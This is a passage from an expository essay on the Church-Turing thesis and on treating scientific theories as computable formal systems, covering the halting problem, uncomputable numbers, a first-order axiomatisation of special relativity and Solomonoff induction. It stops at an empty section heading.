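# The Church-Turing thesis and the treatment of scientific theories as computable formal systems

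## What the Church-Turing thesis says and how it is applied to theories

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can work out by following explicit instructions. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the thesis independently in 1936, and people have since applied it well outside mathematics. One common argument is that other people must be able to work out a good scientific theory's predictions by rule, and that a program can work out anything people can work out by rule. On this view, one can treat a theory as a program, or as a formal system of axioms and rules of inference, in any convenient language. How far the thesis supports this view depends on exactly what Church and Turing claimed.

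### Effective methods and Turing machines

Church and Turing were both working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. It asks for a method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. Anyone who finds such a method can simply present it, but showing that none exists is harder because one first has to define what counts as a method.

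Logicians call the informal notion an effective method. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions for it:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
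4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions. So does the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true regardless of which of those statements are true. With 100 simple statements the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which nobody will ever finish, but the method still counts because the conditions set no limit on the time or patience required. The fourth condition is the vague one, and Turing meant his machines to replace it with something exact.

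In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited paper tape divided into squares. At any moment it scans one square. A finite table specifies what the machine does for each combination of state and scanned symbol. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example has four states. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first, only moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first state in the fourth. The result is an endless row of alternating 0s and 1s separated by blank squares, which Turing reserved for rough work. He also constructed a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and does whatever that machine would do.

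In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proposed two definitions of a computable function. A function is lambda-definable if one can obtain its values by repeatedly substituting expressions into one another according to fixed rules. It is recursive if one can derive its values from a finite set of equations by putting in numbers and replacing equals with equals. Many more definitions followed, and they all pick out the same functions. Any general-purpose programming language can also serve as a definition. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the typesetting language TeX and the video game Minecraft as further examples.

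The proofs that these systems compute the same functions show that each system can simulate the others. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, the physicists Geroch and Hartle (2018) give the example of two programming languages. One can write a Basic program that takes a list of Pascal instructions, determines what Pascal would do for each, and does it, so Basic can solve any problem that Pascal can. The same method connects Church's definitions with Turing's. A Turing machine can substitute one expression into another, as Church's definitions require, because substitution is a mechanical operation on strings of symbols. In the other direction, one codes the machine's tape and state as a number, and each step of the machine becomes an arithmetical function that Church's equations can define. Systems that can simulate a Turing machine, and that a Turing machine can simulate, are called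 Turing-equivalent formalisms. They differ enormously in speed and program length but compute the same functions.

These equivalences are theorems and would hold even if the Church-Turing thesis were false. The thesis is needed only for the step from the informal claim that there is an effective method for a function to the formal claim that some Turing machine computes it. The reverse step is easy, because a machine's table is a list of instructions that a patient clerk could follow.

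### Why logicians accept the thesis

Church took the agreement between his two definitions as evidence that he had captured the intuitive notion. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error, since several definitions may agree because they share an omission. The primitive recursive functions, which in the 1920s looked like a candidate for everything calculable, had already proved too narrow. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive.

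Turing had a better argument, based on what a person does when calculating rather than on comparing definitions. The word "computer" in his paper means such a person, because computing was a job in 1936.

Turing considers a person who calculates by writing symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because in an infinite supply some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, one has to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 digit by digit to tell whether they are the same number. Each step can shift the person's attention by at most a fixed distance. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind", and only finitely many states matter. For readers who distrusted states of mind, Turing also described a person who does one step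 at a sitting, then forgets everything but leaves a note on how to continue. The rest of the work is then determined by the symbols already written and the note, which is itself a finite string of symbols. A Turing machine can reproduce each of these steps in one or more moves.

Turing proved that if human calculation by rule has these features and no others, then a Turing machine can do all of it. The thesis itself is not a theorem, because no mathematical proof shows that the list of features is right. Turing accepted this, and wrote that all arguments for the thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

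Kurt Gödel admired Turing's analysis but came to think it had a gap. He wrote in 1972 that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This may be a good objection to a claim about everything minds can do, but it seems weaker against the thesis, since someone who acquires new ways of thinking halfway through is no longer just following the instructions they started with.

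Others have tried to prove the thesis as a theorem. Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a calculation is a deduction from its instructions, that first-order logic can express every mathematical deduction, and that a Turing machine can find every proof in first-order logic. The last step is Turing's own theorem, but the second is again an informal claim about what people do. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, make this objection and conclude that the historical arguments are more than enough to establish the thesis but fall short of mathematical proof. That conclusion seems right. Church described what it would take to refute the thesis in a letter to the Polish logician Józef Pepis, which Harry Deutsch and Oliver Marshall quote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*. He reasoned that if a function is calculable by rule,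 there must be a valid proof of each of its values. No known system of logic could supply all those proofs for a function that is not recursive, so a counterexample would involve "an utterly new principle of logic".

### What no program can do

Turing's definition made it possible to prove that some problems have no effective method. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

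Suppose some program X takes the text of any program and an input, always stops, and correctly prints whether that program "halts" or "does not halt" on that input. One can then build a second program P that takes a program's text and uses X to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If X prints "halts", P goes into an endless loop. If X prints "does not halt", P stops. Now suppose P is given its own text. If P halts, X must have printed "does not halt". If P runs forever, X must have printed "halts". X is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist, a result known as the halting theorem.

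The theorem concerns the whole family of halting questions. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single program answers all of them correctly and always stops. For any one program and input, either a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "does not halt" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Geroch and Hartle compare the halting problem to a job in which an employer hands over one case after another. A clever idea may settle the next few cases, but the job never becomes routine.

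Physical theories involve numbers more often than yes-or-no questions, so computability has to be defined for real numbers too. A real number is computable if some program, given any positive rational number as the permitted error, prints a rational number within that error of it and stops. The number π is computable, and so is almost any number one can think of offhand. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

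Geroch and Hartle give an explicit example. Arrange all pairs of a program and an input in a fixed order. Let aₙ be 1 if the nth program halts on its input, and 0 if it does not. Then let

K = a₁/3 + a₂/9 + a₃/27 + … + aₙ/3ⁿ + …

This is a definite number between 0 and 1/2, but no program can compute it, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If a₁ is 0, the remaining terms add up to at most 1/6, so K is at most 1/6. If a₁ is 1, K is at least 1/3. An approximation with an error below 1/27 is therefore either under 0.21 or over 0.29, which shows whether a₁ is 0 or 1. One then subtracts the first term and finds a₂ in the same way with an error below 1/81, and in general aₙ with an error below 1/3ⁿ⁺². Geroch and Hartle ask only for 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, which is slightly too coarse to separate the two cases.

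A program can still approximate K from below. It runs the first ten programs on their inputs for ten steps each and adds up the terms for those that have stopped. Then it runs the first hundred for a hundred steps, the first thousand for a thousand, and so on. The sums never decrease, and they converge to K, but there is no indication of how close they are. If the first program stops only after 10¹⁷ steps, the estimate will jump by 1/3 at that late stage. No program can produce estimates that converge to K from above, because running both programs until their estimates were close enough would give K to any desired accuracy, making K computable.

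A number can be computable even if the obvious way to calculate it fails. Geroch and Hartle define a second number, M, as the sum of the terms 1/(3ⁿ × L), where L is the number of steps the nth program takes to halt, leaving out programs that never halt. M is computable, although calculating it also seems to require solving the halting problem. Running the first ten programs for 1,000 steps each and ignoring any still running gives M to within 1/100, because the terms left out add very little.

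The one-sided approach to K has a counterpart for sets. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members one by one, though there may be no way to confirm that something is not a member. The pairs that halt form such a set, because a program can run more and more of them for longer and longer and print each one when it stops. A pair that never halts will never appear on the list, but its absence so far doesn't show that it won't appear later.

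The same is true of the consequences of a formal theory. Turing relied on a machine that finds all the provable formulae of first-order logic, and Bédard gives a general procedure that goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, tests whether each is a correct proof, and prints the statement that each correct proof establishes. This procedure eventually prints every consequence of the axioms. It never prints a statement that does not follow from them, but there may be no stage at which one can be sure that the statement will never appear.

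### From rules to programs

The argument that takes a theory to a program runs like this:

1. A scientific theory has to yield predictions that other people can check.
2. To check them, people need public rules that lead from the theory and the experimental conditions to the prediction.
3. Rules that anyone can follow, whatever their talent, are an effective method.
4. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any effective method.
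5. Because the formalisms are equivalent, a program in any of them can do the same.

The thesis supplies only the fourth line, and the fifth is a theorem. The first three are claims about science and need their own defence. In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, William Rapaport defends something close to the second, arguing that nobody can evaluate a theory until its author has put it into some language. He adds that writing a theory as a program has the advantage of forcing the author to fill in every detail, but he claims only that some theories can be written as programs.

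The third premise can hold even though physicists rarely derive predictions by rote. They find derivations by guessing at solutions and choosing approximations that experience has taught them to trust, but only the checking has to be public. If people can confirm by rule that a proposed derivation is correct, a program can generate every possible string of symbols, test each one and keep those that pass, much as in Bédard's recipe. This is far too slow to be practical, but it needs no insight. The premise fails for a theory whose users disagree about what follows from it and have no rule for settling the disagreement. The thesis implies nothing about such a theory until somebody writes the rules down.

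On the second premise, *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) proves that a theory can be checkable even if its predictions are not derivable. There are ways to test a theory other than the natural one, in which a scientist derives one prediction after another and rejects the theory at the first mismatch with the data.

A very small theory shows what the argument delivers when all its premises hold. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, considers a particle that moves along a line at 3 metres per second. The theory is

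position = start + 3 × time.

Written as it stands, this is a statement about real numbers, which have infinitely many digits and do not fit into a computer. Measurements do not deliver infinitely many digits either; they deliver ranges. So the program works on intervals. It takes a lower and an upper value for the start and for the time, and adds three times the lower time to the lower start and three times the upper time to the upper start. If the start lies between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and the time between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, the position lies between 0.9 + 5.7 = 6.6 and 1.1 + 6.3 = 7.4 metres. Better measurements give a better prediction: with a start between 0.99 and 1.01 and a time between 1.99 and 2.01, the range shrinks to between 6.96 and 7.04. Nothing limits how far this can go. If the start and the time are computable numbers, then so is the position. (Functions of real numbers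 that programs can handle in this way have a theory of their own.)

In a case this simple it is easy to run together three different claims:

- **The derivation claim:** whatever predictions a theory lets us derive by rule, a program can derive.
- **The prediction claim:** every quantity whose value a theory fixes is computable.
- **The world claim:** the behaviour of the world itself, and not only our theories of it, is computable.

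The Church-Turing thesis supports the derivation claim, by the argument above, and by itself it goes no further.

Replacing the 3 in Szudzik's example with Geroch and Hartle's number K shows why the prediction claim does not follow. Nobody has proposed such a law, but it would put a particle that starts at 0 at exactly K metres after one second. A program can derive a series of lower bounds on this position that never decrease and that converge to K. It can also derive that the particle will not be beyond 1/2. But no program can narrow the range to any width one asks for. The derivation claim holds here, since a program can derive any bound that a person could reach by following rules, but the prediction claim is false. An experimenter could still test the law to higher and higher accuracy, as Geroch and Hartle point out, but each new level of accuracy would require new ideas about how to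 work out what the law predicts.

The world claim goes a step further. The interval program works with the original law whether or not the particle's exact starting point is a computable number, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it is, since most real numbers are not computable. The program's success is therefore not evidence about the particle itself. Szudzik shows that if the laws of physics can take the form of a suitably computable model, then Turing's thesis follows, because a person with pencil and paper is also a physical system. This result does not justify drawing conclusions about physics from the thesis.

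The 1936 thesis concerns what human beings can calculate by rule. Claims that no physical process or machine can do more than a Turing machine came decades later and need support from physics. Many writers, including Geroch and Hartle, also call such a claim "Church's thesis". In *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, Christopher Timpson therefore warns against using the original thesis to restrict what the laws of physics may be.

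## A theory written as axioms: special relativity in first-order logic

The derivation claim is easiest to assess for a theory that someone has written out in full as a formal system. Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion in the absence of gravity, is one of the few physical theories that exist in that form. A group of logicians in Budapest has rebuilt it in first-order logic. In *A logic road from special relativity to general relativity*, Andréka, Madarász and colleagues (2010) argue that readers can then use the theory without knowing the "tacit assumptions and rules of thumb" that physicists pick up over years of practice. They want plain axioms that are easy to believe and from which all the surprising predictions follow as theorems.

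### Five axioms and a speed limit

The language covers two sorts of thing: bodies, which include anything that can move, and quantities, which serve as numbers for places and times. Its basic vocabulary consists of addition and multiplication, a predicate for inertial bodies (roughly, those that no force accelerates), a predicate for light signals, and a relation W. W(m, b, x, y, z, t) means that m places the body b at the point x, y, z at time t. An observer is any body that places something somewhere in this way, so a bare coordinate system qualifies. An event is the set of bodies that an observer places at one point and time. In words, the five axioms are:

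1. The arithmetic axiom: quantities obey the usual rules of addition, multiplication and order, and every positive quantity has a square root.
2. The light axiom: for any inertial observer, light has the same finite speed everywhere and in every direction, and a light signal can go in any direction.
3. The event axiom: all inertial observers assign coordinates to the same events.
4. The origin axiom: every inertial observer is at rest at the origin of its own coordinates.
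5. The units axiom: two inertial observers agree on the distance between two events that are simultaneous for both, and the speed of light is 1 for everyone.

In symbols, the origin axiom is

∀m (IOb(m) → ∀x,y,z,t (W(m, m, x, y, z, t) ↔ x = 0 ∧ y = 0 ∧ z = 0)),

where IOb(m) means that m is an inertial observer. The others are longer but no different in kind.

The axioms do not include a speed limit for observers. To derive one, suppose that an inertial observer m places another inertial observer, k, at two different points of space-time. Since light has speed 1, k is slower than light if the distance between the two points is less than the time between them. The proof rules out the other two possibilities, that the distance equals the time or exceeds it.

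Suppose first that the distance equals the time. By the light axiom, some light signal is then present at both events. By the event axiom, k also assigns coordinates to both, and by the origin axiom k places both at its own origin, so the distance between them is zero for k. The light signal is at both events for k as well, so the time between them equals the distance and is also zero. The two events then have the same coordinates for k, which is impossible because they are different events.

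Now suppose that the distance is greater than the time. For example, let m place k at the origin at time 0 and two units along the x-axis at time 1, so that k moves at twice the speed of light. A light signal that leaves the origin at time 0 can reach the point (1/2, √3/2, 0) at time 1. The two positions of k and the arrival of this signal lie in one plane of space-time. Any direction in the plane combines a parts of k's path with b parts of the signal's path, and along it the squared distance minus the squared time is 3a². This difference must be zero for light, so a must be zero, and light in this plane can travel only parallel to the signal.

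For k, however, both events happen at k's own location. Halfway between them in k's time, the signal reaches a point from which a second light signal can reach k exactly at the later event, as if a mirror had sent the light back. By the event axiom, m must have coordinates for the meeting of the two signals. That meeting must lie on the first signal's path, because three events always lie on one line if light connects each pair. The second signal therefore runs inside the plane, where it must be parallel to the first and yet meet it. Distinct parallel lines do not meet, so k cannot be faster than light.

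The proof needs a second dimension of space for its plane. Andréka, Madarász and Németi, in *Logical analysis of special relativity theory*, show that a slightly different list of axioms allows faster-than-light observers if space has only one dimension. With two or more dimensions, the axioms rule out such observers but still allow other bodies to go faster than light. Hoffman (2013), in *A logical treatment of special relativity, with and without faster-than-light observers*, gives another axiom system that allows faster-than-light observers. Such dependencies are hard to track in ordinary textbook physics. Stannett (2012), in *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory*, uses Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, because the Budapest proofs are intuitively satisfying and intuition can mislead.

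The axioms also imply the exact sizes of the familiar relativistic effects. In *Vienna Circle and Logical Analysis of Relativity Theory* (Andréka, Madarász and colleagues, 2011), a spaceship that is one kilometre long for its crew is √(1 − v²) kilometres long for an observer m whom it passes at speed v.

### What a program can list and what it can decide

Bédard's procedure of testing every string as a possible proof works for these axioms, so the theorems are recursively enumerable. The procedure also works for a theory with infinitely many axioms, as long as a program can list them. At stage n, the proof-checking program then checks whether any of the first n strings is a proof from the first n axioms.

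For a theory in this form, the derivation claim is a theorem. Its proof does not need the Church-Turing thesis, because writing down the axioms and rules of inference has already made the informal notion of following rules exact.

Listing theorems is weaker than deciding which sentences are theorems, but the two coincide for a complete theory, in which every sentence of the language or its negation follows from the axioms. To settle a sentence, one runs the list until either it or its negation appears. (If the axioms contradict each other both will appear, but then every sentence is a theorem and there is nothing to decide.)

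The five axioms are incomplete. For example, they leave open whether 2 has a cube root among the quantities. In their earlier version, Andréka and colleagues proved that the theory is also undecidable. No program can decide which sentences about addition and multiplication hold in every number system that satisfies the arithmetic axiom, and each of these sentences is also a sentence of the relativity theory.

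They then strengthened the arithmetic so that every polynomial of odd degree has a root. This gives the elementary theory of the real numbers, for which Alfred Tarski had found a decision method around 1930. They also added seven axioms about observers, bodies and the direction of time. One requires that any two observers find each other's clocks running slow by the same factor, and another requires that every body is either an observer or a light signal. With these additions, the theory is complete and decidable.

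The theory's decidability depends on the axiom that every body is an observer or a light signal, which few physicists would want to assume. Without this axiom, the theory allows a body that returns to an observer's position once in every unit of time. The times of its visits behave like the whole numbers, so questions of arithmetic can be translated into questions about where the body is. The theory is then undecidable again, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to suitable extensions of it.

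One can also start with a program that prints predictions and look for axioms that imply them. The American logician William Craig proved in 1953 that if the consequences of a theory are recursively enumerable, the theory has a set of axioms that a program can recognise. If the original program prints A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, the axioms are A₁, "A₂ and A₂", "A₃ and A₃ and A₃", and so on, which have the same consequences as the printed sentences. To test whether a sentence is one of these axioms, one counts its repetitions, runs the original program until it has printed that many sentences, and checks whether the last one matches the repeated sentence.

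Philosophers of science took an interest in Craig's theorem because it also applies to part of a theory. A program can go through the theorems and keep those that contain only words for observable things. These theorems therefore have their own axioms, which don't mention electrons or fields. Such axioms are no use to a working physicist, because they explain nothing and the only known way to produce them is to derive theorems from the full theory first. But Craig's theorem shows that a program can list a theory's consequences exactly when they follow from a system of axioms.

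### Calculation as deduction

All this covers only what follows by the rules of first-order logic, whereas physicists use whatever mathematical arguments they find convincing. Saul Kripke's defence of the Church-Turing thesis depends on whether first-order logic can express all of these arguments.

Kripke treats a calculation as a deduction from its instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a two-line program. The first line puts 2 in a storage location r, and the second adds 3 to whatever r contains. If the two instructions have been executed in that order, it follows logically that r holds 5 at the end. Hilbert's thesis is the assumption that first-order logic can state every step of a mathematical argument. If the thesis holds, Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 guarantees that every valid deduction has a formal proof, which Turing's proof-finding machine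 can find.

To calculate a function at 7, the machine lists what follows from the instructions until it reaches a sentence of the form "the value at 7 is n". The completeness theorem does not extend to second-order logic, which also generalises over properties. No proof system captures all the valid deductions of second-order logic, and no program can list them all.

In an earlier abstract, *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, Kripke (2000) said that one advantage of this approach is that a single simple theorem covers calculation by both people and machines. Turing's analysis concerned only people, and others had needed a very complicated proof to extend it to machines that do many things at once. Kripke acknowledged that the theorem needs a further thesis to cover all likely future cases, a thesis he said all contemporary logicians believe.

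Logicians' agreement on Hilbert's thesis does not prove it, and one popular argument for it seems to be circular. The argument is that first-order logic is enough because all mathematics reduces to set theory, which is a first-order theory. Berk (1982), in *Hilbert's Thesis*, objects that this reduction establishes the thesis only for someone who already accepts it. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, conclude that the unprovable part of the Church-Turing thesis becomes a corollary of the unprovable part of Hilbert's. This is still progress, because Hilbert's thesis has a long record of its own. Mathematicians have formalised a great many arguments, and a counterexample would be an argument they accept but cannot formalise in first-order logic.

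Treating instructions as premises is not limited to calculation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Physical laws can replace the instructions. If a prediction follows from the laws by any mathematical argument, and first-order logic can state both the laws and the argument, then a program can find the prediction. This supports the derivation claim.

### Computing a quantity by searching for proofs

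The same kind of search can also produce numbers. Take a quantity q in a theory with listable axioms. Suppose every bound on q that follows from the axioms is true. Suppose also that for every positive rational number ε, the axioms imply some statement of the form a < q < b, where a and b are rational and b − a is less than ε. Then q is a computable number.

The program that computes it takes ε as input and lists the theorems until it reaches one of the form a < q < b with b − a less than ε. The second assumption guarantees that such a theorem will appear. The program then prints the midpoint of a and b and stops. Since the bounds are true, the midpoint is within ε of q.

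When the spaceship moves at half the speed of light, its length for m is √(3/4) kilometres. The arithmetic axiom guarantees that this square root exists, and squaring candidate values proves that it lies between 0.86 and 0.87, then between 0.8660 and 0.8661, and so on to any precision. The theory as a whole is undecidable, but this doesn't prevent the program from computing the length, because the program never has to establish that something is not a theorem.

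Both assumptions are necessary. If the axioms were consistent but not sound, the provable intervals would agree with one another and narrow to some number, but that number might not be the true value of q. If the provable intervals stopped shrinking at some width, the program would run forever when asked for a narrower one. A sound theory with listable axioms can therefore make an uncomputable prediction only if it fixes a value for which its axioms do not prove arbitrarily narrow intervals.

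The imaginary law that puts a particle at K metres is such a case. Stating it requires enough arithmetic to describe programs and count their steps, which the returning body would supply. Lower bounds on K are then easy to prove. If a program halts after 500 steps, a record of those steps proves that it halts. Upper bounds close to K are harder to prove because they require proofs that particular programs never halt. Strong axioms can prove this for many programs, but if they could prove it for enough programs to bound K to any desired accuracy, K would be computable.

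So for every sound theory whose axioms a program can list, there is some width such that the theory cannot prove that K lies in any narrower interval. Geroch and Hartle expected each new level of accuracy to require new ideas. Below that width, the new ideas have to be new axioms. Adding true axioms can lower the limit, but some limit remains as long as a program can list all the axioms.

The axioms alone do not fix the value of K. A model of the axioms is a structure in which they hold, and by the completeness theorem whatever is true in every model has a proof. If K is below some number b but no proof shows it, the axioms must also have a model in which K is b or more. In that model the "whole numbers" include infinitely large ones, and some program that really runs forever halts after an infinitely large number of steps. K has a single value only because people mean the ordinary whole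 numbers, and no first-order axioms single those out. Anyone who counted all the models of a first-order theory as equally good would find that every quantity with the same standard value in all of them is computable.

Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, finds the same gap when asking what it means for a theory to be deterministic. The demon is Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intelligence that knows the present state of everything and works out the future from it. Determinism could mean that the theory allows only one history from each starting state, that one can deduce the later state from the earlier one, or that a program can compute it. Longley gives several reasons why searching through all the proofs may fail to turn deduction into computation.

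One concerns the starting state. A description in words may specify that a particle starts at exactly 0, but a program that receives the position only as ever better approximations can never confirm this. Another is that the language may be unable to express the facts the deduction must start from or the conclusion it should reach.

A third reason is that the demon may use infinitely long proofs. The ω-rule lets one conclude that a statement holds for every whole number from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. With this rule, one could prove that a program never halts by proving that it has not halted after one step, after two steps, and so on. K would then have provable bounds of every accuracy, but no program could search through the proofs, because a proof can have infinitely many premises. Nobody could write out such a proof either, so this is not a counterexample to the derivation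 claim.

### Theories as classes of models

Many philosophers of science deny that a theory is a set of sentences. In the 1950s Patrick Suppes proposed to axiomatise a physical theory by defining, within set theory, the class of structures to which it applies, much as mathematicians define a group. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), identified the theory with its class of models and treated the choice of language as secondary. On this semantic view, a formal system is at best one description of the theory. Physicists seem to treat a theory as unchanged when they restate it in a new vocabulary, whereas a set of sentences belongs to one language.

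The work on relativity offers a partial reply. Robert Goldblatt had axiomatised the geometry of space-time in a vocabulary quite different from that of observers and light signals. Andréka and colleagues report that Madarász proved that, with some additions to the Budapest axioms, the terms of each theory can be defined in the other. The two theories are then equivalent in an exact logical sense, and a program can translate the theorems of one into those of the other. The equivalence also implies that every sentence of the relativity language that is true in the intended space-time models has a proof. For theories like this, it hardly matters whether one starts from the sentences or from the models. Work on new axiom systems continues. *Groups of Worldview Transformations Implied by Einstein's Special Principle of Relativity* (2026) formalises one in which any relation between two inertial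 observers' coordinates is also available to every other inertial observer.

A stronger argument for the semantic view is that no first-order axioms can describe certain classes of models. A physicist may intend the quantities of a theory to be exactly the real numbers, but any listable first-order axioms that are true of the real numbers also have a model with only as many quantities as there are whole numbers. Likewise, K has a single value only if we restrict attention to models with the ordinary whole numbers. On the semantic view this restriction is part of the theory, so the prediction claim can fail even though nothing is wrong with the theory.

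The derivation claim still holds for a theory given as a class of models, because anyone who wants a prediction has to describe the class in some language and reason about it from accepted principles. Suppes used set theory, whose standard axioms are a listable first-order theory. A program can therefore list everything provable from those axioms about the models, even if no program can list everything true in them.

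### Skill and idealisation

A different objection is that even a perfect set of axioms would leave out most of what physicists know. Thomas Kuhn, in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described "force equals mass times acceleration" as a law-schema, which takes a new form for each kind of problem. For a falling stone it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², and for a pendulum mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². Students learn to find the right form by working through examples, and Kuhn thought that no further rules could replace this training. Nancy Cartwright, in *The Dappled World* (1999), used Otto Neurath's example of a banknote that the wind carries across a square. Mechanics can't predict the banknote's path without a model of the forces on it, and Cartwright doubts that such a model always exists.

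Axiomatising relativity makes explicit what physicists assume within a derivation, but it still does not settle whether a laboratory on the rotating Earth counts as an inertial observer. Some accounts of physical theories include this connection between the mathematics and nature. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (Ziegler, 2008) describes a theory, in the style of the German physicist Günther Ludwig, as a part of nature, a mathematical theory, and a mapping between physical and mathematical objects. Only the mathematical theory is a formal system. Choosing which part of nature the theory covers requires judgement. For example, engineers successfully design audio systems with Ohm's law, although Maxwell's equations describe alternating currents more accurately.

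One reply is that the derivation claim covers only what people can derive by rule once they have settled which equations apply. If there is no rule for choosing the equations, a program has no procedure to carry out at that step. This reply defends the claim but narrows it, since a program for the mathematical part of a theory would not do the physicist's whole job. Kuhn's own example suggests, however, that the boundary can move. Once somebody has written down the pendulum equation, it can become an axiom, and using it for the next pendulum takes no skill.

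Ziegler argues that every theory is unrealistic about something, so the objection that such axioms describe idealised objects counts against the theory's accuracy but does not invalidate a proof of what one can compute within it.

Approximations cause more trouble, because they can undermine the soundness that the proof search relies on. For small swings, physicists replace sin θ with θ, which makes the pendulum equation easy to solve. But adding "sin θ = θ" to the exact laws would make the axioms contradict each other, since the sine of 0.1 is about 0.09983. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the search could return any interval. The remedy is to state the approximation with its error, by saying that sin θ differs from θ by at most θ³/6 for positive θ. This statement is true, and so are the bounds derived with it. For many approximations that physicists trust,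 though, nobody has proved a bound on the error. A program can carry out these calculations as well as a person can, but nothing guarantees how close its approximate result is to the value that the theory determines.

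## Theories as programs in Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting how a sequence of data will continue by using every theory that one can write as a program. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats theories as programs more thoroughly than any other proposal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, writes, "I identify theories with programs." He guesses that the standard model of particle physics, with gravity added, would fill about three pages of first-order logic, and that a naive program to simulate it would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He admits that the axioms are probably inconsistent and that the step from them to the program is not obvious.

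### The weighted mixture

In Solomonoff's setting all observations arrive as one string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has printed. For any string x, let

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make the machine print x.

The machine may print more after x, and each p ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is S(x1)/S(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

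The weight 2^(−length) is the probability that fair coin flips would spell out the program, so S(x) is the probability that the machine prints x first when its input is coin flips. Bédard proves that the weights add up to at most 1 by assigning each program an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the program's weight. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which the definition of p rules out.

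Two programs that Hutter also compares can produce the data 110010010000111111011010. One prints the binary digits of π. The other copies the rest of its input to the output, which amounts to assuming that the data are coin flips. Suppose that the π program has 30 bits and the copying instruction has 10, though the real lengths depend on the machine. To print n bits, the copying program needs 10 + n bits of input, so its weight is 2^(−10−n), while the weight of the π program stays at 2⁻³⁰. Before any data arrive, the copying program has about a million times the weight of the π program. Each digit halves the copying program's weight, so the two weights are equal after 20 digits, and after all 24 the π program has 16 times the weight of the other. The next digit of π is 1. If these are the only two programs considered, the predicted probability of a 1 is 16/17 + (1/17 × 1/2) = 33/34, or about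 0.97.

This follows from a general result called dominance. Let T be any machine that turns random input into output, and let P(x) be the probability that its output starts with x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states that if the description of T takes b bits, then S(x) is at least 2^(−b) × P(x) for every string x. The bound holds because the universal machine's output starts with x whenever its coin flips spell out the description of T, which has probability 2^(−b), and then supply an input on which T's output starts with x, which has probability P(x).

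Dominance limits the total error. Suppose the data really come from P.

1. By dominance, the natural logarithm of P(x)/S(x) is never more than b × ln 2.
2. This logarithm is a sum with one term per bit, namely the logarithm of the true probability of that bit divided by the predicted one.
3. The expected value of each term is at least twice the squared difference between the true and the predicted probability of a 1. (This is Pinsker's inequality.)
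4. The expected squared differences therefore add up to at most b × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 × b, however long the data go on.

If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 347, so on average fewer than 35,000 predictions in an endless series will be off by 0.1 or more. If it takes 20,000 bytes, Hutter's figure for known physics, the total is at most about 55,000. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind fourteen years after his original proposal, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences.

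The bound does not determine when the errors occur. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) shows that after a long run of 1s, the method gives more probability to a 0 at position 2²⁰ than at a typical position nearby, because a short program can specify 2²⁰. The total bound keeps such spikes rare.

The method can also confirm exact laws, which some older methods cannot. Laplace's rule of succession gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 after n bits of which k were 1s. If a 1 stands for a black raven, then after 1,000 ravens, all black, the rule gives a probability of about 0.001 that the next million will all be black. This probability approaches zero as the future run gets longer, so the law that all ravens are black has probability zero whatever the observations. Solomonoff's mixture includes a short program that prints 1s forever, and this program has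 positive weight from the start.

### What the Church-Turing thesis contributes

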